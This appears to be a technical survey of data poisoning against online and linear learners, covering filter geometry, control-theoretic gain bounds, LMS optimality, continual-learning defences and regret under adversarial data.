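For a small learning rate, this makes a ball of radius about 1/√σ invariant, which is 10 instead of 100 when σ = 0.01. A much smaller ball would not be invariant. In one dimension, an attacker can send z = 1 until θ reaches 1 and then z = 1/θ, which barely satisfies the condition, and θ climbs slowly towards 10. With η = 0.001, it takes more than 80,000 poisoned points to reach 9. Bose and colleagues use the larger ball only as the region in which to search for the worst case, and their final certificates are tighter.

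### When a filter blocks a direction

An attacker usually wants to move the parameters in a particular direction, and a filter may block that direction entirely. Wang and colleagues analyse this for a linear classifier trained by online gradient descent on the logistic loss. The attacker may insert up to K points that pass the filter, and succeeds if the final model is within a tolerance δ of the target θ†. In terms of z = yx, the update is

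θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ηz/(1 + exp(θ(t)ᵀz))

The multiplier of z is always positive, so every accepted point pushes the parameters in its own direction. The push weakens as the classifier becomes more confident about the point.

A norm filter accepts every point with ‖x‖ ≤ R, which is a ball around the origin that includes arbitrarily small points in every direction. The attacker can therefore send points in the direction from the current model to the target, and each one closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The number of points needed to reach precision δ grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With η = 0.01, R = 1, a target of length 1 and a starting distance of 2, by the bound in the proof, the attacker needs at most about 1,220 points for each factor of ten in precision. For small R the number grows in proportion to 1/R, so a tight norm filter delays the attack but doesn't prevent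 it.

Other filters can make the target θ† unreachable. Suppose the accepted values of z all lie in a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the ray from the origin in the direction θ† − θ(0) misses this set. Then no number of poisoned points can produce θ†. The final model differs from θ(0) by a sum of accepted values of z with positive weights. If that sum equalled θ† − θ(0), dividing it by the total weight would give a weighted average of accepted values that lies on the ray. This is impossible because any such average stays in the convex set.

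Wang and colleagues call the first case the easy regime, because the attack is easy, and the second the hard regime. In the intermediate regime, the filter accepts points in the attack direction but none close to the origin, and the outcome depends on the size of the accepted points. In one of their examples, a single parameter starts at 0.5, the target is 1, and η = 1.

| Accepted values of z | Poisoned points needed |
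|---|---|
| Anything up to 10 | 1, with z ≈ 1.63 |
| Only 10 | At least 8 |
| Only 20 | At least 551 |
| Only 2.5 | Impossible: the first point overshoots to 1.06 |

The large points work slowly because the classifier is already confident about them.

### Three filters and a two-dimensional example

With a labelling oracle, the attacker supplies only the features, and a person or program assigns the label. If the labels follow a linear rule with weights v, every accepted z satisfies vᵀz ≥ 0. The component of θ along v therefore never decreases, so the attacker cannot move the learner from θ = 0 to −v.

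The other two filters compare a point with the average of its class in a clean dataset. The centroid filter accepts a point if it lies within a set distance of that average. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages.

Suppose the positive class averages (2, 0) and the negative class averages (−2, 0). Multiplying each point by its label centres both classes on (2, 0). The centroid filter accepts a disc around this point, and the slab filter accepts a vertical strip. To reverse the classifier, an attacker has to push θ to the left. If the disc's radius or the strip's half-width is less than 2, every accepted point lies to the right of the vertical axis, so θ can only move right. If the radius or half-width is greater than 2, the filter accepts points near the origin in every direction, and the attack is easy again.

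Blocking one target can leave other bad models reachable. Let the second feature be standard normal noise and the strip run from 1 to 3. If the norm limit permits, the attacker can send z = (1, 10) repeatedly. Once these points dominate, θ points along (1, 10) and misclassifies about 42% of clean points with first coordinate ±2. A disc of radius 1 keeps θ within 30 degrees of the horizontal, which limits the error to about 0.03%, but it rejects 32% of those clean points, while the strip rejects none.

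### Results on easy and hard problems

Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and slab filters on four two-class problems. Most of the attacks targeted the reverse of the best clean classifier.

| Problem | Features | Poisoned points, and share of clean stream |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 9 | 80 (25%) |
| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 200 (2%) |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 100 (1.25%) |
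| Pictures of bags and sandals | 784 | 100 (1.25%) |

The norm filter was weak because slightly loosening a tight limit let attacks succeed quickly. The centroid filter showed all three regimes as its threshold increased. The slab filter showed all three only on the film reviews and was strong on the other three problems. One attack directly maximised the classifier's loss instead of aiming at the reversed model, so the slab filter's success did not depend only on blocking attacks aimed at that model.

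These tests measured the final model. In further tests, attackers supplied 20% of the stream and tried to cause errors throughout learning. The slab filter kept the error rate low, and the centroid filter typically kept it below the share of poisoned points. The breast cancer data was the hardest to attack, and the film reviews were the easiest.

Two constructed problems show how much the task matters. In the first, there is one feature, every clean point has z = 1, and the only poisoned point the filter accepts has z = −1. With η = 1, a poisoned point that turns θ negative takes it no lower than −0.5, and the next clean point makes it positive again. Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker can't cause more errors than the number of points it inserts, apart from a possible error on the first point.

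The second problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them. A poisoned point of the same length can lower 1,000 parameters at once, reducing their sum by at least 15.8, while ten clean points raise the sum by at most 5.2. If the attacker inserts one poisoned point after every ten clean ones, then with probability above 99% the learner makes more than 500,000 errors on a million clean examples, or at least five per poisoned point.

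Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* For normally distributed classes, they prove that linear learners can resist poisoning without further defence if the classes are far apart, each has low variance, and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. The geometry of the filters suggests that separation helps because a filter can accept nearly all the clean data and still exclude the origin when the classes are compact and far apart. If the classes overlap, a filter loose enough for the clean data also admits points that push the learner in the wrong direction.

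### Attacking the filter

The guarantees for the centroid and slab filters assume that the defender fits the filters to clean data. Wang and colleagues note that this data is rarely completely clean and design attacks on the fitting step. Against the centroid filter, the attacker adds points that move a class average towards the origin. In the two-dimensional example, adding 20 copies of (−5, 0) to 100 clean positive points moves the average from (2, 0) to (0.83, 0). A disc of radius 1 around the new average contains the origin, so the attack becomes easy. The disc also rejects every clean positive point whose first coordinate is 2.

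In the experiments, 20 poisoned points per 100 clean ones in the fitting data broke the centroid filter on every problem except breast cancer. The slab filter held up better, and on each problem some threshold still gave high accuracy, but a defender would need trusted data to find it. Even when the filter was fitted to clean data, accuracy was usually best at moderate thresholds, because strict ones removed most of the clean data and loose ones let poisoned points through.

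Refitting the filter during learning creates another weakness. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that flags network traffic far from the average of recent traffic. The average follows the same update as the mean estimator, with η = 1/n for a window of n points, but the detector accepts points within a distance r of its current average. An attacker who always sends a point at the edge of the accepted region moves the average by r/n each time, without limit. With η = 0.1 and r = 3, the average moves by 3 after ten points and by 30 after a hundred, whereas the fixed filter |z| ≤ 3 would keep it from ever passing 3.

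Kloft and Laskov consider two remedies. The first is to have the detector average all the data it has seen. Then i attack points move it by at most r·ln(1 + i/n), where n is now the number of initial points. With n = 100, moving the average by five radii takes about 14,700 points instead of 500, but the detector becomes slow to follow real changes in the traffic. The second remedy is to limit the attacker to a share ν of the traffic. In their simplest model, where the detector accepts all clean points, the average displacement settles at ν/(1 − ν) radii, or about 0.05 when ν = 5%.

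### Models retrained from scratch

Many developers retrain a model on old and new data together instead of updating it point by point. For this case, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) calls a target model reachable if some set of poisoned points makes the average gradient at the target zero. A gradient step on all the data would then leave the target model unchanged.

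To move logistic regression to a target θ, an attacker needs a minimum share of poisoned points. Suppose every clean point has z = 1 and the attacker wants θ = −0.1, which reverses every prediction. For training to end there, the points' gradients, each multiplied by θ, must sum to zero. Each clean point contributes 0.0525 to this sum and a poisoned point can contribute as little as −0.278, so the attacker needs at least 0.19 poisoned points per clean point. The most effective poisoned points have z ≈ −12.8. If a filter requires |z| ≤ 1, the attacker needs 1.1 per clean point, almost six times as many. Least-squares regression has no such minimum when features and labels are unrestricted, because a single extreme point can contribute a gradient of any size.

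An attack can greatly reduce accuracy even when it falls well short of its target model. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues chose a target model whose accuracy is 71 percentage points lower than the clean model's. They estimated that reaching it requires 1.15 poisoned images per clean image, but could prove a minimum of only about a quarter of that. With 0.1 poisoned images per clean image, their attack reduced accuracy by 64 percentage points, from 92% to 29%. When they clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean data, accuracy dropped by 27 percentage points instead.

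## How far does poisoned data move a learner, and for how long?

Control theory measures how much effort an attacker needs to reach each parameter value and how quickly clean data undo the damage, neither of which the reachable set shows. It does this by comparing the size of the error with the size of the disturbance over a whole run.

### Worst-case gain and average response

For the scalar mean estimator, the gap e(t) between the poisoned and clean estimates starts at 0 and responds to the attacker's alterations w(t) as follows:

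e(t+1) = (1 − η)e(t) + ηw(t)

The H∞ norm is another name for the gain, the square root of the largest possible ratio of error energy to disturbance energy. The H₂ norm measures the average response to random noise. If w(t) is independent noise with variance 1, the squared H₂ norm is the long-run variance of e(t). Casti and Zampieri (2024) use this quantity in *Stochastic models for online optimization* to judge learners that track a moving target from its gradients.

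The gain of the mean estimator takes two lines to derive. For η ≤ 1, the new gap is a weighted average of e(t) and w(t), and the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares:

e(t+1)² ≤ (1 − η)e(t)² + ηw(t)²

Let E and W be the total energies of e and w. Summing over all steps gives E ≤ (1 − η)E + ηW, so E ≤ W. An attacker can bring E/W arbitrarily close to 1 with a long enough constant push, so the gain is exactly 1 at every learning rate up to 1.

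For random noise, repeating the earlier calculation of the long-run variance V with a general learning rate gives

V = η/(2 − η)

This is 0.053 at η = 0.1 and 0.005 at η = 0.01. The two norms therefore respond very differently to the learning rate. In a push, the attacker adds the same amount to every point for a while and then stops. As pushes get longer, the error energy moves from one norm to the other.

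| Length of push | Energy ratio at η = 0.1 | Energy ratio at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 10 steps | 0.38 | 0.049 |
| 100 steps | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The top row matches the values for random noise because independent draws don't reinforce each other, so on average each one contributes only its own energy.

A smaller learning rate reduces the effect of random noise, since positive and negative draws cancel, but not the effect of a push that always has the same sign. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the estimate's standard deviation due to the clean data from 0.23 to 0.07. If an attacker adds 0.5 to every point, however, the estimate ends up 0.5 too high at either rate. An attacker who alternates between adding and subtracting 0.5 moves the estimate by only 0.026 at η = 0.1.

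### Recovery after the attack

Once the attacker stops, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − η. The gap halves in about 6.6 steps at η = 0.1 and in about 69 steps at η = 0.01.

A short burst of poisoned data moves a slow learner less than a fast one, but the slow learner takes longer to recover. Suppose the attacker adds 1 to ten points in a row. The faster learner's estimate is then off by 0.65 and the slower learner's by 0.096. About 20 steps after the attack ends, both are off by 0.08, and after 50 steps the errors are 0.003 and 0.058. Summed over the whole run, each learner's errors total exactly 10, because summing the update equation gives Σe = Σw at any learning rate. The slow learner has a smaller total squared error, 0.49 against 3.8, because squaring penalises one large error more than many small ones.

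A learner that averages all its data (a learning rate of 1/t) recovers more slowly the more data it has seen. If an attack ends at step n, the learner needs another n clean points to halve the error.

The effects of past and present disturbances can be combined in one inequality. If the mean estimator starts with an error e(0), then

|e(t)| ≤ (1 − η)^t |e(0)| + max |w|

Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if its error never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting error and fades to zero with time, though not necessarily exponentially. The second can be any increasing function of the largest disturbance that is zero when there is no disturbance. If a learner has this property, bounded poisoning causes bounded damage, and the learner recovers when the poisoning stops.

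A learner that updates by θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ηw(t) has no term pulling it back, so a constant push w moves it without limit. Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector behaves this way when the attacker supplies all the accepted traffic, because the accepted region moves along with the average.

Eising and Dörfler (2024), in *On analysis of open optimization algorithms*, prove a closely related statement in terms of energy. For a broad class of optimisation algorithms, they give a numerical test that, if passed, guarantees

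total error energy ≤ V(initial error) + μ² × total disturbance energy

Here V is a function that is zero when the algorithm starts at the solution, and μ bounds the gain. The test also shows that the algorithm converges exponentially without a disturbance. For the mean estimator, repeating the earlier sum with a nonzero e(0) gives Σe² ≤ e(0)²/η + Σw². Reducing η increases the first term, because the estimator recovers more slowly, and leaves the second unchanged.

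### The least-mean-squares theorem

The same inequality holds for gradient descent on squared loss in linear prediction with any number of features, and no other learner can improve on its worst case. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1996) proved both results in *H∞ optimality of the LMS algorithm*. In adaptive filtering, this learner is called the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule. Engineers had used it for decades and regarded it as an approximation to exact least squares that needed less computation.

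Suppose each label is y(t) = x(t)ᵀθ* + v(t), where x(t) holds the known features, θ* the true weights, and v(t) an unknown disturbance that may include noise, modelling errors or poisoning. The learner updates

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ηx(t)(y(t) − x(t)ᵀθ(t))

Let e(t) = x(t)ᵀ(θ* − θ(t)) be its prediction error, measured against the undisturbed label. The theorem requires η‖x(t)‖² to stay below 1, and it requires the features to keep carrying information, in the sense that the sum of ‖x(t)‖² grows without limit. The smallest achievable value of the worst-case ratio

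Σe(t)² / (‖θ* − θ(0)‖²/η + Σv(t)²)

is then 1, and LMS achieves it.

The proof tracks the remaining parameter error δ(t) = θ* − θ(t). Write r(t) = e(t) + v(t) for the gap between the observed label and the prediction. Expanding the square of the updated error and rearranging gives, at each step,

‖δ(t+1)‖²/η + e(t)² = ‖δ(t)‖²/η + v(t)² − (1 − η‖x(t)‖²)r(t)²

The step-size condition makes the last term negative or zero, so dropping it leaves an inequality for each step. Adding up these inequalities cancels the intermediate values of δ and leaves Σe² ≤ ‖δ(0)‖²/η + Σv². This bound holds however v is chosen, so it covers adaptive attackers. It also holds if an attacker chooses the features, provided that they stay within the norm limit.

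No learner can do better, because an attacker can set every label to the learner's initial prediction, x(t)ᵀθ(0). The learner then receives the same data it would receive if θ(0) were correct and there were no disturbance. If it changed its predictions on this data, it would make errors when θ(0) was correct, and its ratio would be infinite. It therefore has to keep predicting x(t)ᵀθ(0), and under the attack its errors are as large as the disturbances. As the run gets longer, the initial term in the denominator becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 1.

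Recursive least squares, which recomputes the best fit to all past data after every point, lacks this protection. Hassibi and colleagues compared it with LMS in a test with one feature equal to +1 or −1. The worst-case gain of LMS with η = 0.9 stayed at or below 1, while that of recursive least squares exceeded 1 and grew with the number of observations. The most damaging disturbance for recursive least squares was strong at the start and then faded. With η = 1.5, which violates the condition, both gains exceeded 1 and LMS did much worse than recursive least squares. The mean estimator has a gain of 3 at that rate, because each update overshoots and an attacker who alternates signs can amplify the swings.

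When the task is to estimate an average, recursive least squares with no prior guess is the running average. Hardy's inequality shows that its error energy can approach four times the disturbance energy. The running average is the better choice against independent noise, because its variance falls to zero, but it isn't the best choice against an attacker.

Many learners are optimal in this sense, so optimality alone is a weak reason to choose one. Hassibi and colleagues point out that if the learner may see the current label before estimating its undisturbed value, it can also achieve a ratio of 1 by repeating the observed label, without learning anything. LMS has further advantages over the other optimal learners. For example, when the disturbances are Gaussian, it minimises an average loss that weights large errors exponentially.

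The bound can also be loose for a realistic attacker. For fixed features, it applies to the gap between the poisoned and clean runs, with v replaced by the attacker's alterations alone. If an attacker adds 2 to a random 5% of the mean estimator's data, the average squared alteration is 0.2, so the long-run average squared gap is at most 0.2. At η = 0.1 the actual gap is about 0.02 on this measure, because poisoned points at random times mostly don't reinforce each other. An attacker who could put the same total squared alteration into one long run of points would come closer to the bound.

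The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath show in *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation* that gradient descent on squared loss has a worst-case ratio close to 1 if the network starts near the true weights, the disturbances are small, and conditions like those for LMS hold. If the network starts farther away, training can get stuck at a poor solution and the ratio can be arbitrarily large. They consider their result most relevant when data arrive in real time and can't be stored, and less relevant to repeated training on a fixed dataset.

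### Faster learning and larger errors

Many learners use momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one and speeds up convergence. Poisoned data change the gradient, so a method's robustness to poisoning depends partly on how it responds to gradient errors. *Accelerated Gradient Methods with Biased Gradient Estimates* (Gürbüzbalaban, Syed and Aybat, 2025) compares the speed and robustness of several methods when these errors may be random, biased or adversarial.

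Their most exact results are for quadratic losses. Let m and L be the curvature of the loss in its flattest and steepest directions. If the error energy is the sum of the excess losses over the run, no method in their family can have a gain below 1/√(2m). This limit again comes from a persistent push. Under a constant gradient error g in the flattest direction, any method that settles does so where the true gradient cancels g. That point is g/m from the optimum and has an excess loss of g²/(2m).

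Gradient descent achieves this minimum at every learning rate up to 2/(L + √(Lm)). At higher rates its gain is

η√L / (√2(2 − ηL))

The learning rate that converges fastest without errors is 2/(L + m), and its gain is √(L/m) times the minimum. The table below applies the formulas to a loss with curvatures of 1 and 100. Its last column gives the long-run average excess loss when each component of the gradient has independent noise with variance 1.

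| Method | Steps to cut the distance tenfold | Gain relative to minimum | Excess loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 1/L | 229 | 1 | 0.0075 |
| Gradient descent, η = 2/(L + √(Lm)) | 126 | 1 | 0.055 |
| Gradient descent, η = 2/(L + m) | 115 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Nesterov's method, standard setting | 22 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Heavy-ball method, fastest setting | 11 | 10 | 2.6 |

The last increase in gradient descent's learning rate reduces the number of steps by about 8% but multiplies the worst-case gain by ten. Nesterov's method, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, offers a much better tradeoff. It is ten times as fast as gradient descent at η = 1/L and has the same worst-case gain, though random noise affects it 2.4 times as much. The heavy-ball method takes half as many steps as Nesterov's, but its worst-case gain and sensitivity to random noise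 are both much higher.

Nesterov's method looks less safe when the loss needn't be quadratic. Eising and Dörfler computed upper bounds on a similar gain for losses with curvature between 1 and 6. The bounds were 1.00 for gradient descent, both at η = 1/L and at a tenth of that rate, 1.77 for Nesterov's method, and 5.68 for triple momentum, which is faster still. Their test gave no finite bound for the heavy-ball method. These figures may overstate the true gains, but their order matches the trade-off on quadratics.

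Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also connect the worst case to the probability of unusually bad runs. They use a risk measure that gives exponentially more weight to runs with a large total loss, and a parameter sets the strength of this weighting. For quadratic losses and Gaussian noise, the measure is finite only if the parameter is below a limit proportional to 1/gain². In their example with curvatures of 1 and 3, the limit for gradient descent is 4 at the highest learning rate that keeps the gain at its minimum, and 4/3 at the rate that converges fastest. They also derive upper bounds for other smooth losses with a single minimum and curvature bounded away from zero. These bounds show a similar trade-off and allow biased errors, but the losses of large neural networks generally fall outside this class.

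### A sequence of poisoned tasks

The learner in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* trains on one task after another and can't return to earlier data. The paper studies when the learner still converges to the right model as the number of tasks T grows. After each task, the learner minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters. With one parameter and one data point per task, this is the mean estimator with a learning rate η(t) that the learner can choose at each step, where a large penalty means a small η(t).

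The paper classifies attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed share of the tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks K stays finite as T grows. It is unbounded if the allowed average energy M per attack grows at least in proportion to T. It is shifted if the alterations have a nonzero average given what the attacker knows, and otherwise it adds only zero-mean noise.

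| Attack | Does the learner converge? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent, unbounded, zero-mean | No guarantee is possible |
| Infrequent, of any size | Yes, if it checks tasks against each other |
| Frequent, bounded, zero-mean | Yes, and a better penalty speeds it up |

The one-parameter learner is enough to prove both negative results. Suppose the attacker adds Δ to every task, and let P be the product of all the factors 1 − η(t). The expected error m(T) then satisfies

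m(T) − Δ = P(m(0) − Δ)

If P goes to zero, the expected error goes to Δ. If it doesn't, some of the initial error remains, so the learner can fail even on clean data. Any penalty that lets the learner follow the truth also lets it follow the attacker. By the input-to-state bound, however, the attack contributes an error of at most |Δ|, so the learner's error stays bounded even though it does not converge to zero.

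With zero-mean noise, the final estimate is a weighted average of the tasks. The T weights sum to almost 1, so their squares sum to at least about 1/T, and the noise adds a variance of at least about M/T. This variance never vanishes if M grows in proportion to T. If M is fixed, a plain average of the tasks brings the variance to zero as T grows.

The defence against infrequent attacks has to detect them, which is harder than looking for large updates. After an undetected attack, a clean task also causes a large update, because it pulls the model back. The paper's task-to-task verification removes this ambiguity by combining two consecutive updates so that the earlier state drops out. For the mean estimator with a constant rate,

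[θ(t) − θ(t−1)] − (1 − η)[θ(t−1) − θ(t−2)] = η[y(t) − y(t−1)]

where y(t) is the data point for task t. For example, suppose an attack has left θ at 5 and the next two clean points are 0.1 and −0.2. With η = 0.1 the updates are −0.49 and −0.471, which look alarming, but the combination is only −0.03. When the score is too high, the learner discards both tasks and returns to the model it had before them.

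The convergence proof assumes a linear model with the same true weights for every task, features that keep carrying information, and an attacker who alters only labels. The final squared parameter error is then at most proportional to K²/(pT), where p is the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm. The stronger result mentioned earlier, which lets K grow more slowly than T, also requires the clean noise to have light tails, so that the learner can use a stricter threshold. In the formula for the mean estimator, the score doesn't change if the attacker shifts two consecutive tasks equally, so a long run of equal shifts would raise the alarm only at its beginning and end.

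When nearly every task contains zero-mean poisoning, discarding suspicious tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from, so the second defence, robust feature defence, adjusts the penalty instead. An attacker gains most by concentrating noise in the direction to which the parameters are most sensitive. The learner therefore strengthens the penalty in that direction until the most vulnerable directions are equally sensitive. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/T under an existing penalty, and the paper derives a smaller upper bound for the new penalty in the special case where the set of vulnerable directions stays fixed.

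The experiments split two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, into 100 tasks of 500 images each. An attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. Task-to-task verification, set to flag any score above 2.5 times the recent average, detected every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, where only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and iCaRL, which stores old examples and retrains on them, ran without the defence and converged more slowly.

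The CIFAR-100 experiment was an easy test of detection because the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features, shifting every image's feature vector by a distance of 277. This attack altered features rather than the labels covered by the theorem. The ten attacks were placed at random among 100 tasks, so long runs of poisoned tasks were unlikely.

In another CIFAR-100 experiment, the attacker could add zero-mean noise to every task, and robust feature defence sped up convergence and reduced the loss of accuracy. iCaRL did better than elastic weight consolidation against the ten shifted tasks because its stored clean examples held the model in place. It did much worse against frequent noise because it had no penalty to limit the model's most sensitive directions.

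## What does low regret guarantee when an adversary supplies the data?

Regret bounds compare a learner's total loss with that of the best fixed choice on the same data, and they hold no matter who supplied the data. A learner that follows poisoned data closely can therefore have low regret. Gain bounds, by contrast, limit the learner's error in proportion to the size of the attacker's alterations, a quantity that does not appear in regret bounds.

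### The gradient-descent bound

In online convex optimisation, the learner chooses each θ(t) from a convex set, and each data point z(t) determines a convex loss ℓ(θ, z(t)). The set has diameter D, the largest distance between any two of its points, and the loss's gradient has length at most G. The best fixed choice, u, must come from the same set.

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced gradient descent for this game. The learner moves by −ηg(t), where g(t) is the current gradient. If this takes it outside the set, it goes to the nearest point inside. To bound the regret, start with convexity, which means that the loss never falls below its tangent:

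ℓ(θ(t), z(t)) − ℓ(u, z(t)) ≤ g(t)·(θ(t) − u)

Next, look at how one update changes the distance to u. Returning to the nearest point of a convex set cannot increase the distance to a point in that set, so

‖θ(t+1) − u‖² ≤ ‖θ(t) − u‖² − 2ηg(t)·(θ(t) − u) + η²‖g(t)‖²

Rearranging this and using ‖g(t)‖ ≤ G gives

g(t)·(θ(t) − u) ≤ [‖θ(t) − u‖² − ‖θ(t+1) − u‖²]/(2η) + ηG²/2

In the sum over T rounds the intermediate distances cancel. The first squared distance is at most D², and therefore

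Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The learning rate η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes DG√T.

With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is 0.01 and the regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per round. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can use the rate D/(G√t) in round t, for which Hazan proves a bound 1.5 times as large. In general, no learner can guarantee regret of a lower order than DG√T.

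The proof requires no assumption about the source of the data. Each inequality holds for every sequence, so the proof still works if the adversary knows the algorithm and sees θ(t) before choosing z(t).

Squared loss allows a much smaller regret bound because it curves upwards everywhere, which adds an extra term, −½(θ(t) − u)², to the convexity inequality. *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss* (2022) reproduces Hazan's proof for such losses. With a learning rate of 1/t, the extra term cancels all the distance terms, leaving a regret of at most ½G²(1 + ln T). For the scalar mean estimator, this rate produces the running average. If all points and estimates lie between −3 and 3, then D = G = 6, and over 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 184, whereas DG√T is 3,600. The running average has a higher worst-case gain than the estimator with a constant rate, so regret and worst-case gain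 can rank learners differently.

### Low regret on poisoned data

Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, but an attacker replaces every point with 3. The mean estimator with η = 0.1 starts at 0 and follows θ(t) = 3(1 − 0.9^t). Its loss in round t is 4.5 × 0.81^t, so its total loss never exceeds 23.7. The best fixed choice for the replaced data, u = 3, has zero loss. The regret is therefore at most 23.7, or about 0.002 per round over 10,000 rounds.

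On the clean data, an estimate of θ has an expected loss ½θ² higher than an estimate of 0. The same run therefore has a regret of about 44,900 against the correct estimate of 0, or 4.5 a round. Both calculations are right, but regret on observed data uses the losses on the points that reached the learner, while regret on clean data uses the losses on the points it would have received without the attack.

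Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, separate the two by writing g(t) for the true gradient and g̃(t) for the one the learner receives. Since g(t) = g̃(t) + (g(t) − g̃(t)), and no two points in the set are more than D apart,

Σ g(t)·(θ(t) − u) ≤ Σ g̃(t)·(θ(t) − u) + D × Σ ‖g(t) − g̃(t)‖

The gradient-descent proof bounds the first sum on the right. The second sum depends on how much the attacker changed, and here it grows in proportion to T, as the actual harm does. Any useful bound on clean regret must limit this second sum, usually through a corruption budget.

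Regret can be measured on the losses the learner observes or on the clean losses, meaning those before corruption, and the right choice depends on what the attacker altered. A spam filter's performance on a new kind of spam matters because the spam is real, but a spammer who marks old spam as legitimate has only falsified the feedback. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) makes this distinction for a learner that combines expert predictions. If the predictions are corrupt, the observed losses determine how well the learner did. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) treats the case where only the feedback is corrupt, and measures regret on the clean losses. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that standard algorithms achieve observed regret of order √T at any level of corruption, but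 argues that this is not the "correct" notion for its problem.

### Adversaries who react to the learner

Ordinary regret is hard to interpret against an adaptive adversary, who might have chosen other losses if the learner had played u. Arora and colleagues show how a learner could exploit this. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary assigns every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action incurs a loss of 1 in almost every round, but its regret stays constant because every alternative has the same loss in those rounds.

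They propose policy regret instead. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. If the learner plays X₁, …, X_T, its policy regret is

E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The second term is the loss the learner would have incurred by playing y from the first round, with the adversary reacting to y. Against an oblivious adversary, the whole expression equals ordinary regret.

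No learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses an action y that the learner plays in round one with some probability p > 0. The adversary assigns zero loss in round one. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y and 0 otherwise, regardless of the learner's later actions. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), but playing any other action throughout would have given zero loss. If the learner chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin between two actions, its expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

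Less extreme adversaries can also defeat standard algorithms. EXP3 chooses actions at random and lowers the probability of those that have done badly. An adversary can compute these probabilities and set each action's loss equal to its probability. This drives EXP3 towards choosing uniformly, so with k actions it incurs a loss of about 1/k in every round. If it had always chosen the same action, the probability the adversary computed for that action would have fallen, and the total loss would have grown more slowly than the number of rounds T.

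The impossibility proof needs an adversary who never forgets the first move. An adversary has memory m if its losses depend only on the current action and the m before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0, and a fixed cost for changing actions corresponds to memory 1. Arora and colleagues give a simple remedy for bounded memory: play each action for a batch of τ rounds, then give an ordinary algorithm the average loss as if the batch were one round. If that algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds and τ exceeds m, the policy regret is at most

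τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the learner's losses are the same as if it had always played that action. The first m rounds of each batch account for the middle term of the bound. For example, if R(J) = √J, m = 1 and T is one million, batches of 100 rounds give a bound of 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. In general, the bound grows as T^(2/3).

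More structure can restore the usual √T rate. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves this rate in games where each player sees only part of the state. The adversary has bounded memory and follows a fixed response rule that changes smoothly with the learner's policy. The learner estimates this rule and keeps one policy for a long stretch, until the data contradict its model. A matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything but limits the total strength of its reactions to order √T. A penalty for changing actions requires only a short memory but can exceed this limit, so neither condition implies the other.

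### Thresholds and endless mistakes

The gradient-descent bound requires convex losses, and the number of classification errors is not a convex loss. With this loss, adversarial data can cause many more mistakes than random data. Consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that assign label 1 to every x at or above a threshold a, and label 0 below it. Suppose one such threshold labels every point correctly, so the learner's regret is its number of mistakes.

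With random data, mistakes soon become rare. After n points, the learner is uncertain only about the gap between the largest point labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1. If the next point falls in this gap, it is one of the two points nearest the threshold among all n + 1. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1). Summing over 10,000 rounds gives fewer than 19 expected mistakes.

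An adversary can instead send the midpoint of the gap every time and give it the label the learner didn't predict. The learner then errs in every round, but either label leaves half the gap, so some threshold still agrees with all the labels. The adversary doesn't need to watch the learner to cause many errors. It can choose a threshold uniformly at random and prepare the midpoints that narrow the gap around it, which makes every label a fair coin toss. Any learner then errs in half the rounds on average.

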